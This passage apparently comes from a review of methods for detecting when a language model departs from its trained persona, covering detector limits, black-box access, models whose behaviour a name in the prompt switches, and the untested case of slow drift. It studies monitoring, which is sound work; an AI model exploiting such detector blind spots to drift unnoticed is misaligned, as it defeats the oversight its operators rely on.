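The largest model these detectors were tested on has 14 billion parameters, so their accuracy may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. Most of the methods also need access to the model's weights, internal activity or output probabilities. A shop that rents its assistant through an outside company's interface may see only text, in which case it could use the neighbour measures of Ganguly and colleagues but not functional attribution.

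None of these studies tests whether a detector can detect a model's gradual drift from its trained persona. The tests on models with two ways of answering come closest, but a name in the prompt switches those models' behaviour at once. In a slow drift, each reply might differ only slightly from the one before, so the shop would have to compare new replies with a fixed set of trusted examples and accumulate weak evidence over many replies, as an e-process does.
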